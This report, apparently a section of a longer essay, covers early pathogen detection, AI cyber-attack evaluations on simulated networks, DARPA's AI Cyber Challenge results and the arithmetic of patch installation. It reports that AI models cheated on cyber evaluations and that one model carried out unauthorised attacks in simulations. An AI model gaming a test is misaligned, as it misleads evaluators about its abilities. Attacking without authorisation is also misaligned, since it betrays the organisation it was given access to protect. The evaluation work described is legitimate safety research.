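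Covering a city would be expensive but not impossible. The Danish home with lamps only in its common rooms used 30 of them for 76 residents, or about one for every 16 square metres of common room. If each lamp cost $1,000, equipping that home would cost $30,000. A city of a million people with 10 square metres of shared indoor space each would need about 640,000 lamps, which would cost $640 million before installation and replacements. Mass production could make lamps much cheaper, but a government would still want better evidence before buying them for everyone.

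### Detecting an unknown germ

Pathogen-neutral sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage or fluid from a patient's lungs, and a computer searches the results for anything suspicious. It could therefore detect a germ that nobody has seen before, whereas ordinary tests look for known germs.

The method has already worked for individual patients. In January 2020 Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai used it on a sample from a patient in Wuhan and identified a new coronavirus within days. Companies used the published sequence to design vaccines. But infected people had already carried the virus abroad, so identifying it quickly in one patient did not give governments enough warning to contain it.

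Routine testing of sewage might give earlier warning, though the new germ's genetic material would be a tiny share of the total. Suppose that when one person in 1,000 is infected, the germ contributes one in every 10 million fragments of genetic material in a city's sewage. A laboratory that read 100 million fragments would find about ten from the germ. If it read a billion, it would find about ten when only one person in 10,000 was infected.

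If infections doubled every three days, that improvement would give about ten days' extra warning. Cheaper sequencing can make warnings earlier still, but each further ten days would require reading ten times as many fragments again. A trial of the whole defence would have to measure both how early the warning came and what officials did with it, since a germ keeps spreading while they decide whether to believe the result.

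### AI attacks on practice networks

In computer security, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI systems on "cyber ranges", simulated networks where an attack can do no real harm. Its hardest corporate range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts.

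A newer version of the same model soon did better. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, it completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", a second range that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts give only a rough measure, since six successes are compatible with a true success rate from 26 to 88 per cent.

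These networks were easier targets than well-run real ones. AISI had already given the models access, nobody was defending the networks, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once inside, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against good defences.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* reports that AI defenders placed in simulated networks significantly reduced the attacking AI's success. Simply buying a defence and switching it on may do much less. When AISI used AI agents to look for weaknesses in its own research platform, one basic commercial alarm system did not flag any of their activity.

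When an AI agent manages a company's defences, its success in a simplified simulation may not carry over to a real company. Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, point out that leading commercial security products now contain AI that makes its own decisions. The agent therefore has to adjust a product whose workings it cannot see.

The scores can understate or overstate a model's ability. AISI limited how much computation each model could use, and expected better results with more. But in July 2026 it reported finding cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability. A model that finds a shortcut through a test may look better at the intended task than it is.

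Some tests also raise doubts about whether AI would be a reliable defender. In September 2026 AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. If a company gave such a system wide access to its network to protect it, the system might attack the company instead.

### AI that repairs software

The best-known defensive test was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. In the final in August 2025, seven teams' systems had to find and repair flaws without human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in real open-source software, which anyone can inspect and reuse. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the results.

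| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 63 |
| Planted flaws found | 54 |
| Planted flaws repaired | 43 |
| Real, unplanted flaws found | 18 |
| Repairs supplied for real flaws | 11 |

Together, the teams found 86 per cent of the planted flaws, up from 37 per cent in the semi-final a year earlier, and repaired 68 per cent, up from 25 per cent. Repairs took an average of 45 minutes, and each successful task cost about $152. That is much less than many of the rewards companies pay for reports of flaws, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars.

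The totals combine the work of all seven systems, so a defender who used only one would probably have found and repaired fewer flaws. Even together, the systems left 20 of the 63 unrepaired, including 11 that they had found. The real flaws were also harder to repair in C than in Java. Twelve were in Java programs and six were in C programs, but DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that all 11 repairs were for Java.

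These results support Garfinkel and Dafoe's hope that cheap searches for flaws could eventually favour defenders, but they do not show that defenders are ahead now. The 43 repairs out of 63 came from a competition with no attackers, and the six successful attacks out of ten took place on AISI's ranges, which had no defenders, so comparing the two figures does not show who is winning.

Defenders have used AI on working systems too. In AISI's two-week exercise on its own platform, every model it tried found something worth repairing. On a larger scale, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave early access to Mythos Preview to defenders including the Linux Foundation and 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. The number of repairs that reach users would be a better measure of the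 project's success than the number of flaws it finds.

### The race to install repairs

Searching software for flaws helps both defenders, who can repair them, and attackers, who can exploit them. The teams in DARPA's competition agreed to release all seven systems publicly, which lets small software projects use them but also lets attackers study them.

A published repair can help attackers by showing them which part of the software was faulty, so people who have not installed the repair may be in more danger than before. Writing repairs faster does not solve this problem unless people also install them faster.

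Suppose half of the computers still vulnerable install a repair every h days, and attackers are ready to use the flaw a days after the repair comes out. The average computer will then be exposed to attack for

(h/0.693) × 2^(−a/h)

days. The table shows the result for different speeds.

| Time for half of the remaining computers to install the repair | Attackers ready after 1 day | Attackers ready after 7 days | Attackers ready after 30 days |
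|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 42 days | 37 days | 22 days |
| 7 days | 9 days | 5 days | 0.5 days |
| 1 day | 0.7 days | 0.01 days | Almost none |

If AI cut the time attackers need to prepare from 30 days to one, computers whose owners are slow to install security updates would be exposed for nearly twice as long. Owners who cut their installation time from 30 days to one would more than make up for this, reducing average exposure from 22 days to less than one.

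Many organisations are much slower than that. In 2024 the American telecommunications company Verizon reported that organisations took about 55 days to repair half of a group of serious flaws that attackers were known to use. The median time before somebody detected mass attacks on such a flaw was five days. From those two figures, the formula gives an average exposure of about 75 days. The real average could be longer, because some owners never install the repair.

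People often delay installing a repair because it might break something else, and AI could also speed up installation by testing for this. But the CrowdStrike failure shows the danger of sending a change to millions of computers at once. Hospitals and power stations may also have to delay a repair until they can safely stop the machine.

Restricted release gives defenders a head start on these repairs, but that head start may be shrinking. In 2026 AISI found that open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best restricted models had four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI warned that its result does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the recent jump in performance by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

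### Present tools and mature ones

Measurements of AI go out of date quickly. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could complete, with 80 per cent reliability, cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI calculated that the length of tasks models could complete at that reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. On that trend, models would have reached eight-hour tasks nearly two years after Sonnet 4.5's release. By May 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded every time at all six of AISI's tasks that would take experts at least eight hours.

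Biology trials have the same problem, and take longer to run. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last participant left the laboratory, by which time developers had released better models. Their trial is still a useful baseline. Repeating it with the same tasks and newer models would show whether AI had begun to overcome the practical obstacles, as well as whether its knowledge of biology had improved.

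Small trials also cannot establish the extreme reliability that invulnerability needs. A defence that stopped all of ten independent attacks might still let through as many as a quarter of future ones. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that it lets through fewer than one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 attacks without a failure. The earlier calculation with a million potential attackers required fewer than one in 100 million. Showing that would take about 300 million attacks without a failure, and attackers would change their methods in the meantime.

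Evidence about who can find the next software flaw may be obsolete before researchers publish it. Trials of physical defences may stay relevant for longer. Better AI will not change how much ultraviolet light it takes to disable a particular virus, although it might help engineers make cheaper lamps or help an attacker choose a germ that spreads another way. A filter that works today should still remove particles of the same size in 50 years if somebody maintains it.
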